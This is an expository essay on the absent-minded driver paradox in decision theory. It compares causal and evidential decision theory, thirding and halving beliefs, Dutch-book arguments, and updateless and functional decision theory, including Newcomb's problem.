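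The principle about maximising also has a weakness. Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, which Piccione and Rubinstein discuss at the end of their paper, assumes that states of the world don't depend on what the agent does. A farmer deciding whether to water a field can treat "rain" and "no rain" as states because watering doesn't affect the weather. But "I am at the second intersection" depends on what the driver does, since he can be there only if he continued at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that one way to resolve the paradox would be to stop requiring agents to maximise expected payoff in such cases. They call following the best plan from the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but say they have no firm view on the right resolution.

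## Does the agent control one choice or all of them?

When the driver calculated that he should lower p from 2/3 to 1/3, he assumed that the new p would apply at his current intersection and, if that was the first, at the second one too. He also assumed that his probability of being at the first intersection stayed at 3/5. That probability depends on what he did earlier, so the two assumptions are consistent if he controls his present and future choices but not his past ones.

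The p a thirding driver chooses depends on how much he thinks he controls. If he can change only what he does at this intersection, he is content with 2/3. If the new p applies from now on, he settles at 4/9. If it applies at every intersection, including one he may already have passed, he settles at about 0.53. Much of the argument about the driver is therefore about what he should hold fixed when he considers a change.

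Piccione and Rubinstein sort the 1997 replies to their paper by two questions: whether the driver plans before he sets out, and whether at an intersection he can control his later choices. The replies by Aumann, Hart and Perry, by Gilboa, by Battigalli and by Halpern answer these questions differently, but all four endorse 2/3. The economist Barton Lipman described the approach that leads to 4/9.

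### Changing only the present action

In their 1997 article *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection can decide only what happens there, so when he considers a change, he should hold fixed the p he uses elsewhere.

Let q be his chance of continuing at this intersection, and p his chance of continuing at the other. If this is the first intersection, exiting gets him 0, and continuing takes him to the second, where he can expect 4 − 3p. Choosing q is then worth q(4 − 3p). If this is the second intersection, choosing q is worth 4 − 3q. A thirder gives these cases probabilities of 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), so he expects

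(4q + 4p − 6pq)/(1 + p).

At p = 2/3, the terms containing q cancel, and he expects 8/5 whatever he does. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Exiting is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry call a strategy action-optimal if it passes this test: the agent can't gain by changing a single action while following the strategy on every other occasion. If p were below 2/3, the driver would gain by continuing for certain this once, and if it were above 2/3, he would gain by exiting. So his only action-optimal strategy is p = 2/3, which is also the best plan he could make at the bar.

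Schwarz finds it unsatisfying that the plan passes because of a tie. A driver certain that he uses 2/3 elsewhere is indifferent between all values of q, so it's unclear why he should be certain that he will choose 2/3. The formula also gives the wrong values for the alternatives. In the bar, a trip with a fair coin is worth 5/4, but at an intersection the formula gives using the coin a value of at least 3/2, whatever p the driver assumes. If he had to pay for his randomising device, or could choose only between a few biased coins, he would need some other way to rank his options.

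Aumann, Hart and Perry say that, because the driver is absentminded, he can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. On their view, he picks the best plan in the bar, and the test at the intersection only checks that he has no reason to abandon it.

He does need the planning stage, because bad strategies can pass the test too. Suppose a driver goes through two junctions that he can't tell apart, turning left or right at each, and earns 1 for turning right both times and nothing otherwise. If he always turns left, he earns nothing. Turning right just once would also earn him nothing, so no single change is an improvement and "always left" is action-optimal. Tewolde and colleagues give a larger game in which a strategy worth 0 passes although the best strategy is worth 5/4, again because changing one action is never enough to reach the high payoff.

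### A driver with no die

Without a randomising device, the original driver has no action-optimal strategy, because each of his two pure strategies gives him a reason to do the opposite.

Aumann, Hart and Perry considered this version not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagree, and think the paradox appears here in full strength.

Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, looks at what such a driver could believe about his own choice if he judges acts causally. Suppose he is sure that he does the same thing at both intersections but unsure which thing it is, and he is 4/5 confident that he will continue. His beliefs then divide as follows:

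- With probability 2/5, he is at the first intersection and continues at both.
- With probability 2/5, he is at the second intersection.
- With probability 1/5, he is at the first intersection and would exit at both.

Continuing now gets him 1 in the first two cases and 4 in the last, for an average of 8/5. Exiting gets him 4 if he is at the second intersection and 0 otherwise, which also averages 8/5. Exiting would look better if he were more confident that he would continue, and continuing would look better if he were less confident. He can reach a stable state of indecision, but this doesn't settle whether he should exit or continue. If he doesn't assume that his two choices match, the options balance when his confidence that he would continue is 2/3 instead of 4/5.

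### Three other ways to restrict a change

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to how the problem is set up. He argues that an information set should never contain two decision points on one path. In his two-agent model, chance determines which agent is at the first intersection, and each agent acts at most once, so the model meets this requirement.

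In this model, thirding is an ordinary calculation. If the other agent continues with probability p, a given agent has a 1/2 chance of acting first and a p/2 chance of acting second. Once someone asks him to act, his probability of being first is therefore 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + p/2), or 1/(1 + p). The only equilibrium in which both agents use the same rule is p = 2/3. The agents also have an equilibrium worth 2, in which one exits and the other continues, but a single driver can't imitate it. So Gilboa has to require symmetry to get the driver's answer, and the justification is that both agents are really one confused person.

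Piccione and Rubinstein object that Gilboa's description rules out by definition that the driver controls what he does later. They also doubt that anyone on the road would think of himself as one of two selves, each taking the other's choice as given.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, gives the agent some control over her future choices. An agent who reconsiders can change her present action, but she can change her later behaviour only at information sets that the original plan would never have reached. The left-or-right game shows why. After a left move, the agent would like to abandon her plan, continue and pick left. But if she continues, at the last step she will assume that she kept to the plan, so she will pick right and lose 6. She should therefore stop.

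Every optimal plan passes Battigalli's test, but some inferior plans pass too. In the same game, the agent could continue after a left move, stop after a right move and always pick left at the end, for an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Given that she will pick left at the end, both earlier choices are correct. Battigalli finds a similar plan in a variant of this game, averaging 3.5 when the best plan averages 4. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that an agent might be able to send an order even when she can't send the facts behind it. For example, an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still be able to signal "fire".

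Joseph Halpern proposes that the driver should assume that any review of his plan takes place at the first intersection. The driver then faces the same calculation as in the bar and keeps p at 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest a possible reason for the assumption, which is that a driver who wants to change his plan would have changed it at the first opportunity, so this must be the first opportunity. But this argument isn't available to a driver who decides to keep his plan, so he has no reason to rule out the second intersection.

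Halpern raised a second difficulty, which Halpern and Pass develop. If the agent in the left-or-right game switched plans after a left move and always knew which plan she was following, she could work out from her plan at the last step what chance did. The two points would then no longer belong in one information set. The driver who expects to settle at 4/9 has the same problem. He has to assume that his new instruction will still be in effect at the next intersection, although he won't remember giving it. If he noticed there that he had changed p, he would know he had already passed an exit.

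### How odd is a one-off change?

Aumann, Hart and Perry called the assumption that a driver can control his choice at another intersection a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the driver will face identical circumstances at the next intersection, with the same beliefs and reasons. They ask what mysterious process would lead him to treat a change of action as an isolated event that is no evidence about what he will do there.

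Each side has a point. The driver at the second intersection can't change what he did at the first. But if an argument leads him to exit, and he would have reasoned the same way at the first intersection, he can't consistently believe that he followed a different rule there. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept this as a condition on the final answer, which has to be the same at both intersections, but they don't apply it while the driver is comparing his options.

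As a result, their driver compares outcomes that no plan could produce. If he always continues, he thinks exiting only at this intersection might get him home, although neither of his pure strategies would.

Aumann, Hart and Perry also complained that nobody had described an explicit scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that it would be just as hard to produce the barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves. They weren't surprised that the paradox disappears once someone adds specific assumptions, and they noted that the experts' assumptions differ. They agreed with the economist Ken Binmore that the right way to proceed will stay unclear until theorists can satisfactorily model the players as algorithms.

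### A change here as a change everywhere

Under evidential decision theory, the driver's choice at one intersection only has to be evidence of his choice at the other, so he doesn't have to ask whether he can control what he does there.

On this view, if a driver without a die exits, he should expect to be someone who exits, and so to leave at the first intersection and get 0. If he continues, he should expect to reach the motel and get 1. He therefore continues, as he planned to, and his reasoning is no longer circular.

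With a die, the answer depends on his beliefs about where he is. A halfer who considers using p everywhere expects 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, so he keeps p at 2/3.

Under thirding, every positive payoff counts twice, and the average number of visits per trip is 1 + p. He therefore expects

2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p),

which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

A count over 900 trips shows what has gone wrong. With p = 2/3, the trips earn 1,200 in total and include 1,500 visits to intersections. Counting each payoff twice gives 2,400, or 1.6 per visit. With p = 0.53, the trips earn only about 1,148 but include about 1,375 visits, so the same double counting gives a higher average of 1.67 per visit. The driver has raised his average by visiting fewer intersections, but he earns less money.

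Schwarz observes that neither Piccione and Rubinstein nor Aumann, Hart and Perry mention evidential or causal decision theory. On his reading, Piccione and Rubinstein implicitly used the evidential theory when they let the new p apply at both intersections, and then mistakenly left the belief of 3/5 unchanged. But a driver who thought he controlled the future but not the past would make the same calculation, and he would not be mistaken to leave the belief unchanged.

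### The four pairings

A driver can combine the two rules for beliefs with the two decision theories in four ways. For each combination, the table gives the p at which he has no reason to switch to a different p, and the expected payoff of that p as judged from the bar.

| Decision theory | Beliefs | Resulting p | Expected payoff from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 |
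| Evidential | Halving | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Evidential | Thirding | about 0.53 | 1.275 |
| Causal | Halving | about 0.74 | 1.316 |

Under causal decision theory with halving, the driver weights q(4 − 3p) by 1 − p/2 and 4 − 3q by p/2. The slope of the total in q is 4 − 6.5p + 1.5p², which is zero when p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. A halfer assigns less probability than a thirder to being at the second intersection, where exiting is better, so he continues too often if he also treats his choices as separate.

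Schwarz showed that a halfer who learns he is at the first intersection must think that a die with chance q of "continue" has only a q/(2 − q) chance of landing that way. When the driver uses this adjusted chance in his calculation, continuing for certain and exiting for certain are still equally good at q = 0.74, worth about 1.49 each. But rolling the die is worth only 1.32, so he would prefer either definite action to the die. If he then settles on one of them, the other becomes more attractive.

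Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, finds the same pattern when home is worth 1 and everything else 0. Whatever coin the driver expects to toss, she would do better not to toss it. Most unstable decisions become stable once the agent can randomise. For example, if Death will wait in whichever of two cities he predicts a person will visit, that person can toss a coin to choose between them, provided Death can't predict the toss. Randomising doesn't help in the driver's case, so on this calculation a causal halfer has no stable choice, and 0.74 is only the point where his preference flips.

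In his 2008 draft, Schwarz suggests that the driver can't change what he does here and leave p alone, because the p in these formulas is what he uses at *any* intersection, including this one. If p changes with his present choice, a causal halfer also gets 4p − 3p² and keeps the plan. This works if the driver can be said to set one rule for the whole trip. It is harder to accept if he is at the second intersection, because he has already used some p at the first, and nothing he does now can causally affect that.

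### Why the best plan passes two of the tests

The top two rows agree on 2/3, and they would also agree with each other if the driver's payoffs were different. For a causal thirder, the gain from continuing instead of exiting at this intersection is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of the expected payoff that the driver calculated in the bar, and the denominator is his expected number of visits. So he expects to gain from a single change exactly when a small change to p, made in the bar, would have raised his expected payoff. No small change would have raised it at the best p, which is 2/3 here, so he expects no gain from changing his choice.

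Tewolde and colleagues prove the general version. For any information set that the agent may reach, a causal thirder's value for an action, multiplied by the expected number of visits, equals the rate at which the advance payoff rises as the agent makes that action more likely. A best plan therefore always passes the causal thirder's test, but a strategy that isn't best can also pass if the slope there is zero. For example, if the driver who always turned left instead turns right with probability p, his payoff is p², which has zero slope at its lowest point, p = 0.

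The evidential halfer applies a stricter test, in which he changes his whole rule at one information set and leaves his rules at the others alone. This change can't affect whether he reaches the information set, and halving preserves the chances of the trips that go through it, so he ranks the rules there as he would have ranked them in advance. He would see that turning right everywhere earns 1 and give up "always left". He has to consider randomised rules as well as definite ones, because a driver who always continues can't gain by always exiting but can gain by rolling a die to decide.

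Tewolde and colleagues report a result they credit to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022): every planning-optimal strategy is stable for an evidential halfer, and every strategy that is stable for an evidential halfer is stable for a causal thirder. Neither statement holds in reverse in general. But when the problem has a single information set, as the driver's has, every strategy that is stable for an evidential halfer is planning-optimal. When there is no absentmindedness, the same strategies are stable for an evidential halfer and for a causal thirder.

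With several information sets, a plan can pass even the stricter test without being the best one. In Piccione and Rubinstein's road with two identical intersections and a toll gate, the best plan is always to go left, for a payoff of 1. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at each intersection and goes right at the gate. He earns 3 if he goes left at the first intersection and right at the second, which happens a quarter of the time, so his expected payoff is 3/4. Changing only his choice at the gate would lower it to 1/4, and changing only the coin's odds would also lower it, because he would be less likely to go left and then right. He can reach the better plan only by changing both rules together.

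These tests are useful partly because finding the best plan can be very hard in large problems, while a strategy that passes the causal thirder's test is easier to find. The result also depends on information sets dividing the decision points into separate groups. Board drops this requirement in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, allowing the driver, for instance, to recognise one intersection but not the other, and constructs a case where a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal.

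### Bets against the other two pairings

A driver who uses either of the other two pairings can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Christopher Hitchcock applied this idea to Sleeping Beauty in 2004. Tewolde and colleagues credit his paper and later ones by Draper and Pust, Briggs, Conitzer, and Oesterheld and Conitzer with clarifying which beliefs go with which decision theory. The bets can be worked out for a driver who tosses a fair coin at each intersection.

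A bookmaker offers the driver one bet in the bar and another at every intersection he reaches. Each bet is on whether he takes the first exit, and all the bets are settled at the end of the trip.

| | He leaves at the first exit | He passes the first exit |
|---|---|---|
| Bet in the bar | loses 12 | wins 13 |
| Bet at each intersection | wins 11, once | loses 10, twice |
| Total | loses 1 | loses 7 |

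In the bar, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the first bet looks good. At an intersection, a halfer still thinks they are equally likely. If he judges acts causally, he considers only the bet in front of him, sees an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and accepts. He does this at every intersection and loses overall whichever outcome occurs.

An evidential halfer has the same beliefs, but he knows that if he accepts here he accepts everywhere. He sees an even chance of winning 11 or losing 20, so he refuses. A causal thirder considers one bet at a time, but he also refuses, because he gives a probability of 2/3 to having passed the first exit or being about to pass it.

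To exploit an evidential thirder, the bookmaker reverses the direction of the bets. In the bar, the driver wins 24 if he leaves at the first exit and loses 22 if he passes it. At each intersection, he loses 26 if he leaves at the first exit and wins 10 if he passes it. An evidential thirder assigns probability 2/3 to passing the first exit and expects to collect 10 twice if he does. He therefore values the intersection bet at 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 26, or about 4.7, and accepts. But he loses 2 overall whether or not he leaves at the first exit. His mistake is to count the second visit twice, first in his beliefs and then in his winnings.

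The other two drivers, the evidential halfer and the causal thirder, each allow for the repetition once. If the bookmaker repeats a bet at every intersection, the halfer values it at 1.5 times what the thirder does, because a trip includes 1.5 visits on average. They therefore accept and refuse the same bets. Aumann and colleagues use the thirder's version of this calculation for their passenger. If he buys a ticket at every intersection, he breaks even at $33.33 per ticket. This is a third of the $100 prize, which matches his belief at an intersection that the car has a 1/3 chance of reaching the end.

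So the bets show that an agent can't choose his beliefs about location separately from his view of what he controls, but they don't show whether thirding or halving is right. A halfer can fairly say that the bookmaker's offer isn't a bet at 11 to 10, because the number of bets depends on the outcome, and that a sensible person would take this into account.

### The case for 0.53

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, nevertheless defend 0.53. They argue that the driver learns something when he reaches an intersection, whereas most writers assume that he learns nothing, since he always knew he would reach one. They divide each of the three possible trips into two time periods, which gives six possibilities, and the driver starts out treating the two periods of any trip as equally likely. When he sees an intersection, he can rule out the second period of a trip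 that left at the first exit, because by then he would already be on the road into the disastrous area.

With a fair coin, leaving at the first exit and passing it are equally likely. Combined with the two time periods, they give four possibilities with a probability of 1/4 each. Seeing an intersection eliminates one of them. If the driver does a standard Bayesian update, the other three get 1/3 each, which is thirding. He then chooses the p that maximizes his expected payoff if he uses it throughout the trip, which is 0.53.

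A halfer who accepted the same six possibilities would instead move the eliminated one's whole 1/4 to the other period of the *same* trip, so that leaving at the first exit still had probability 1/2. Milano and Perea discuss this rule, which philosophers call imaging, and confirm that it leads back to 2/3. They reject it because they can construct bets that guarantee a loss for anyone who uses it. They prove that, for bets of the kind in the table, a driver avoids a guaranteed loss if and only if he uses Bayesian updating.

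Milano and Perea's proof assumes that a driver considering a bet at one intersection has no immediate control over his betting at the other, so he counts only the payoff from accepting the bet now. That is the causal way of judging bets, and a causal bettor does need thirding beliefs. But when the driver chooses p, Milano and Perea let the choice apply at both intersections. They criticise Aumann, Hart and Perry's approach on this point, arguing that the two selves are stages of one person and would change their minds together.

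If the driver treated his bets as he treats his driving, he would be an evidential thirder and would accept the reversed bets above. He would keep p at 2/3 if he instead treated his driving as he treats his bets. The proof therefore supports thirding for someone who judges each act by itself, but it does not support 0.53.

Schwarz's halfer is consistent here, since he treats his choice as applying everywhere in both driving and betting. But he has to hold an odd belief about how his die will land at the first intersection. The causal thirder avoids that belief but has to accept the jump from 4/3 to 8/5. We can't use the driver's payoffs to choose between the two views, because both drivers choose 2/3.

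Milano and Perea also offer a version of the problem with no conflict. The driver may be absentminded at neither exit, one or both, and he drives past an exit without noticing it if he is absentminded there. If he plans to continue, he gets 1. If he plans to leave, he gets home when he is absentminded only at the first exit, and reaches the motel when he is absentminded at both. If these cases have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, planning to leave is worth 4 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.3. When he notices an exit, he can rule out being absentminded at both, and the value of leaving becomes 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. Leaving is still better than continuing, because the case he ruled out would have led to the motel whatever he planned. But a driver who plans to leave does so at the first exit he notices, so he never has to wonder whether he has already made the same choice.

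In the original problem, Milano and Perea accept that their driver will want 2/3 in the bar and 0.53 on the road, and that he can foresee this. If he has to fix p before he leaves, they recommend 2/3. If he is free to choose on the road, they recommend 0.53, and they hold that he isn't being inconsistent, because he has updated rationally on new evidence. Compared with a driver who can't change his p, he would still earn about 52 less over 900 trips. Schwarz adds that someone could sell him one coin in the bar and then charge him on the road to exchange it for another.

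## Updateless and functional decision theory

Under every rule in the last section, the driver works out at an intersection what his choice there is worth. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) instead works out which strategy would have looked best before it observed anything, then does what that strategy prescribes for its current observation. Wei Dai proposed the idea on LessWrong in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He applied it to the driver that September in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a post about the article of the same name by Aumann, Hart and Perry.

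Dai writes about an artificial agent that can read its own source code, S. The agent receives an input containing all its memories and observations, and has to return an output. If S returned a different output for this input, the immediate consequence would be that any program running S on that input would get the different output and continue accordingly. Dai then treats the world as a program that runs S within it. The agent has preferences about how this "world program" turns out, and it picks the output that leads to the outcome it most prefers.

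### The driver as a program

The driver's world program takes two random inputs, i and j, one for each intersection. It has three steps:

1. Run S on i. If the output is "exit", the payoff is 0 and the program ends.
2. Otherwise, run S on j. If the output is "exit", the payoff is 4 and the program ends.
3. Otherwise, the payoff is 1.

Suppose i and j are rolls of a die. S is then a list of what to do for each face, and the program uses the same list at both intersections. There are 36 pairs of rolls, so the driver can work out the average payoff of every possible list.

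| Faces on which he exits | Total payoff over 36 pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 1 |
| 1 | 45 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 48 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 45 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 36 | 1 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Dai's solution is to exit for a third of the possible inputs, here two of six faces, which is the same as p = 2/3.

This calculation doesn't need the probability of being at the first intersection. The program yields one payoff, when it ends, and each pair of rolls determines that payoff, so the driver can average over trips without counting visits. He could still work out the probability afterwards from the p he has chosen. He could also use it to decide, as Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver does while still getting 2/3. One commenter under Dai's post therefore goes too far in arguing that the driver cannot use this probability to decide because it depends on what he decides.

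If he has no die, the program has no random inputs, so S returns the same output both times and he continues, as he had planned in the bar.

Another participant in the same discussion finds UDT unsatisfying as an account of belief because it gets the decision right without using any probability of being at the first intersection. A driver who wants to know how likely he is to be there has to choose between thirding and halving on other grounds.

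### One output at a time, or the whole mapping

As Dai first described UDT, the agent looks for the best output for the input it has actually received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this version, UDT1, as a formula. For input X, the expected utility of returning output Y is

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

The sum runs over every way E that the world programs might turn out, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. M is the probability of E if the agent returns Y for X. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how an agent would come to have one.

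The driver's solution already needs more than this formula, because "exit on two faces out of six" is a decision about the whole list. A driver who had just rolled a 3, and considered only what to do about a 3, would have no reason to treat it differently from any other face. If he assumed that he would treat every face the same way, he would continue on all of them and earn 1.

In February 2010, Dai published a correction with a simpler example. Suppose someone copies you, numbers the two of you 1 and 2, and asks each of you to choose A or B without talking to the other. You each get $10 if your choices differ and nothing if they match.

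Number 1 considers what its own choice implies about number 2's. If it assumes number 2 will match it, either choice earns nothing. If it assumes number 2 will do the opposite, either choice earns $10, so it might as well pick A. But number 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent sets its input aside and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. Here there are four: both choose A, both choose B, 1 chooses A and 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two earn $10 each. The agent picks one of them and looks up its own number. In McAllister's notation, it chooses the mapping f that maximises

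EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

and then returns f(X). Since X doesn't appear in the sum, the agent has to do this calculation only once, as long as it remembers the result.

Two mappings tie for best, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way, for instance by choosing the first one on their list. A fixed rule for ties would also help the agent in Halpern and Pass's game who forgets which of two equally good plans she adopted, because she could recover her plan by recalculating it.

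UDT1 can succeed with the right mathematical intuition. If number 1 assumes that number 2 picks B, and number 2 assumes that number 1 picks A, each chooses correctly, but whoever supplied those assumptions has already solved the problem.

Without the numbers, the copies would be in the driver's position and would have to share one instruction. Their best plan would be for each to toss a fair coin, and they would choose differently half the time, for an average of $5 each. With the numbers, they can tell their situations apart and follow different instructions, but they still need to choose the two instructions together, because how good each one is depends on the other. The same is true of the rules for the intersections and the toll gate on Piccione and Rubinstein's road.

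Comparing whole mappings takes much more work, because an agent with two actions and 20 situations it can recognise has over a million mappings to compare.

### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky was developing a related theory at the same time. In his August 2009 summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the agent chooses as though it controlled the output of a computation. The later and better-known version is functional decision theory (FDT), from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

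The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box, A, containing $1,000, and an opaque box, B. It can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has left B empty otherwise.

Under CDT, the agent takes both boxes. Its choice can't change what is in B, and whatever B contains, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than B alone. Under EDT, it takes only B, because doing so is strong evidence that B is full.

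An FDT agent also takes only B, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work, they will show the same answer to 6288 + 1048, which is 7336. Likewise, when the agent imagines its decision procedure returning "both boxes", it imagines the predictor's model returning "both boxes" too. The agent therefore values taking only B at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

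FDT and EDT disagree when a correlation doesn't come from anyone predicting the agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of the agent's decision.

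The formulas for CDT and FDT are close. In both, V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" means setting one variable by hand and recalculating only what depends on it. Leaving out the agent's model of the world, the agent picks the action a that maximises

- CDT: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)).

A CDT agent sets its physical act, which doesn't change the prediction. An FDT agent sets the output of its decision procedure for the observation x, which changes both the act and the prediction. A CDT agent also updates its beliefs on x, whereas an FDT agent uses x only to identify which output it is setting.

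For the driver, x is the same at both intersections, so he sets a single output for both. Since he doesn't update on having reached an intersection, he values each p at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar.

The numbered copies have different observations, so FDT(1) and FDT(2) are separate variables. Setting one does not determine the other, which is the gap Dai found in UDT1. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy. They add that the difference between the versions matters in some problems with several agents, though not in any they discuss.

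The post *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) calls the usual definition of FDT opaque and redefines the theory as a search over programs, given a computable description of the environment. The new definition is close to Dai's world-program formulation.

Whether taking only B is rational is still disputed. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of 931 philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its agents end up richer. Schwarz rejects this standard in his review, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He holds that in the version where the agent can see into both boxes, taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who take one box leave with a million.

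### Policies in causal and evidential theory

An agent can also choose a policy without asking what would happen if a computation had a different output. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, keeps ordinary causation and adds a variable for the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the policy causes the agent's act, and it also causes the prediction, because the predictor studies what kind of agent is choosing. Choosing the policy "take only B" can therefore cause the million to be in B, although the act of taking only B cannot. Barnett calls this theory policy-based causal decision theory.

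Against the argument that one-boxers end up richer, Barnett accepts the philosopher James Joyce's reply that a decision theory has to evaluate choices from the agent's own point of view. He still takes one box, because from that point of view the agent knows that the prediction tracks her choice.

Barnett also wants to avoid choices that only bring good news. In one of his examples, which also appears in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, an agent has heard that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An infallible and honest predictor writes to her in only two cases: the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. The letter arrives. An EDT agent pays, because paying is proof that the house is sound. But her policy doesn't affect whether she has termites. If she is an agent who would pay, she loses $1,000 every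 time her house is sound and gains nothing in return. Barnett therefore advises her to refuse.

The policy variable raises another problem, because the agent deliberates after the predictor has finished. If her policy caused the prediction, it must have existed before she started thinking. Barnett recognises that he has to explain what a policy is and when it comes into existence.

Everitt and colleagues prove a result that seems to rule out such a theory. They study agents that alternate between acting and observing. For a causal agent, setting the whole future policy gives the same prediction about the next observation as setting only the next action, because later actions can't cause earlier observations. They conclude that CDT has only one natural extension to sequences of choices.

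The two positions are compatible because they use "policy" differently. For Everitt and colleagues, setting a policy means setting a series of future acts, and a prediction made in the past doesn't depend on those acts. For Barnett, a policy is something the agent already has and the predictor can examine. This difference matters in Everitt and colleagues' variation on Newcomb's problem, where the agent can, before choosing, pay $300,000 for a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Their causal agent buys the contract if the predictor hasn't yet made her prediction, and refuses if she has. An agent who reasons as Barnett recommends takes one box without the contract and saves $300,000.

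EDT does split into two versions, action-evidential and policy-evidential. An action-evidential agent estimates the probability of its next observation given its past and its next action. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on all its planned later actions, including those for situations that may never occur. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people want to pet kittens. The agent may meet a kitten, and can pay a doctor beforehand to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent notes that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't draw that conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

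Neither kind of agent is updateless. Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be time consistent, which means that the agent must still consider it best at every later point. A policy-evidential agent therefore can't make rain less likely by planning to do something very out of character if it rains, because once it was raining it would usually prefer to do something else. In another of their variations, the agent may look inside box B before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent avoid looking, because they know that they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents. A UDT1.1 agent has no such fear, because it chooses its response to each sight in advance and keeps to it. (Whether it should keep to it is a separate dispute.)

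### What the driver's case supports

UDT and FDT both have the driver choose p = 2/3, but so do Aumann, Hart and Perry's method and EDT with halving. That choice is therefore no reason to prefer UDT or FDT to the other two.

Dai's argument for UDT rests on how the driver chooses a strategy. UDT doesn't require a belief about location. It compares every available strategy, so it rules out inferior ones such as "always left" at the two junctions, which is action-optimal but earns nothing. It also gives an answer when the driver has no die. These advantages are real, but planning-optimality, which game theorists were already using, has them too. Dai says that UDT is essentially equivalent to planning-optimality in problems like this one.

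He wonders why Aumann, Hart and Perry didn't just have the driver remember or recompute his plan at each intersection. He guesses that this solution looked too simple to publish, or too alien for a human to adopt, and that they didn't have in mind an AI that could rewrite its own decision procedure. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since their driver also makes his plan in the bar and uses action-optimality only to check it.

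The driver's case also doesn't test what is new in these theories, because any strategy gives him one instruction for both intersections. UDT has agents evaluate their strategy from the standpoint they had before their observations, even when they can tell their situations apart, and FDT has them treat a prediction as depending on their choice. Someone could accept the whole analysis of the driver and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The numbered copies come closer to testing what is new, since they can tell their situations apart, but a game theorist could reach the same result by treating them as a team with shared interests and finding its best joint strategy.

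### When are two procedures the same function?

The driver's program runs S twice because the story has one man following one instruction. In other problems, someone has to decide where S appears, and neither theory gives a rule for deciding this.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* already mentions several degrees of similarity. Another procedure might return the same output as S for every input, agree with S only for some inputs, or return only the first part of what S returns. An agent's choice would have logical consequences for all of these, which the theory leaves the mathematical intuition to work out. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory has the same gap. Their formula needs a graph of everything that depends on the decision procedure's output, and they describe finding such a graph from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

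The driver can be used to see how much depends on this. Suppose that at the second intersection he is sometimes so tired that he acts out of habit. With probability r he follows S there, and otherwise he continues with probability 2/3 whatever S returns. At the first intersection he always follows S. If S continues with probability p, his expected payoff is

p(2 + 2r − 3rp).

The best p is (1 + r)/(3r), or 1 if r is 1/2 or less. It is 2/3 when r is 1, meaning S always governs the second intersection, and 3/4 when r is 0.8. When r is 1/2, the best p is 1, and he expects 1.5 from always continuing at S, compared with 4/3 from keeping to the original plan. He therefore needs to know r to work out which strategy is best.

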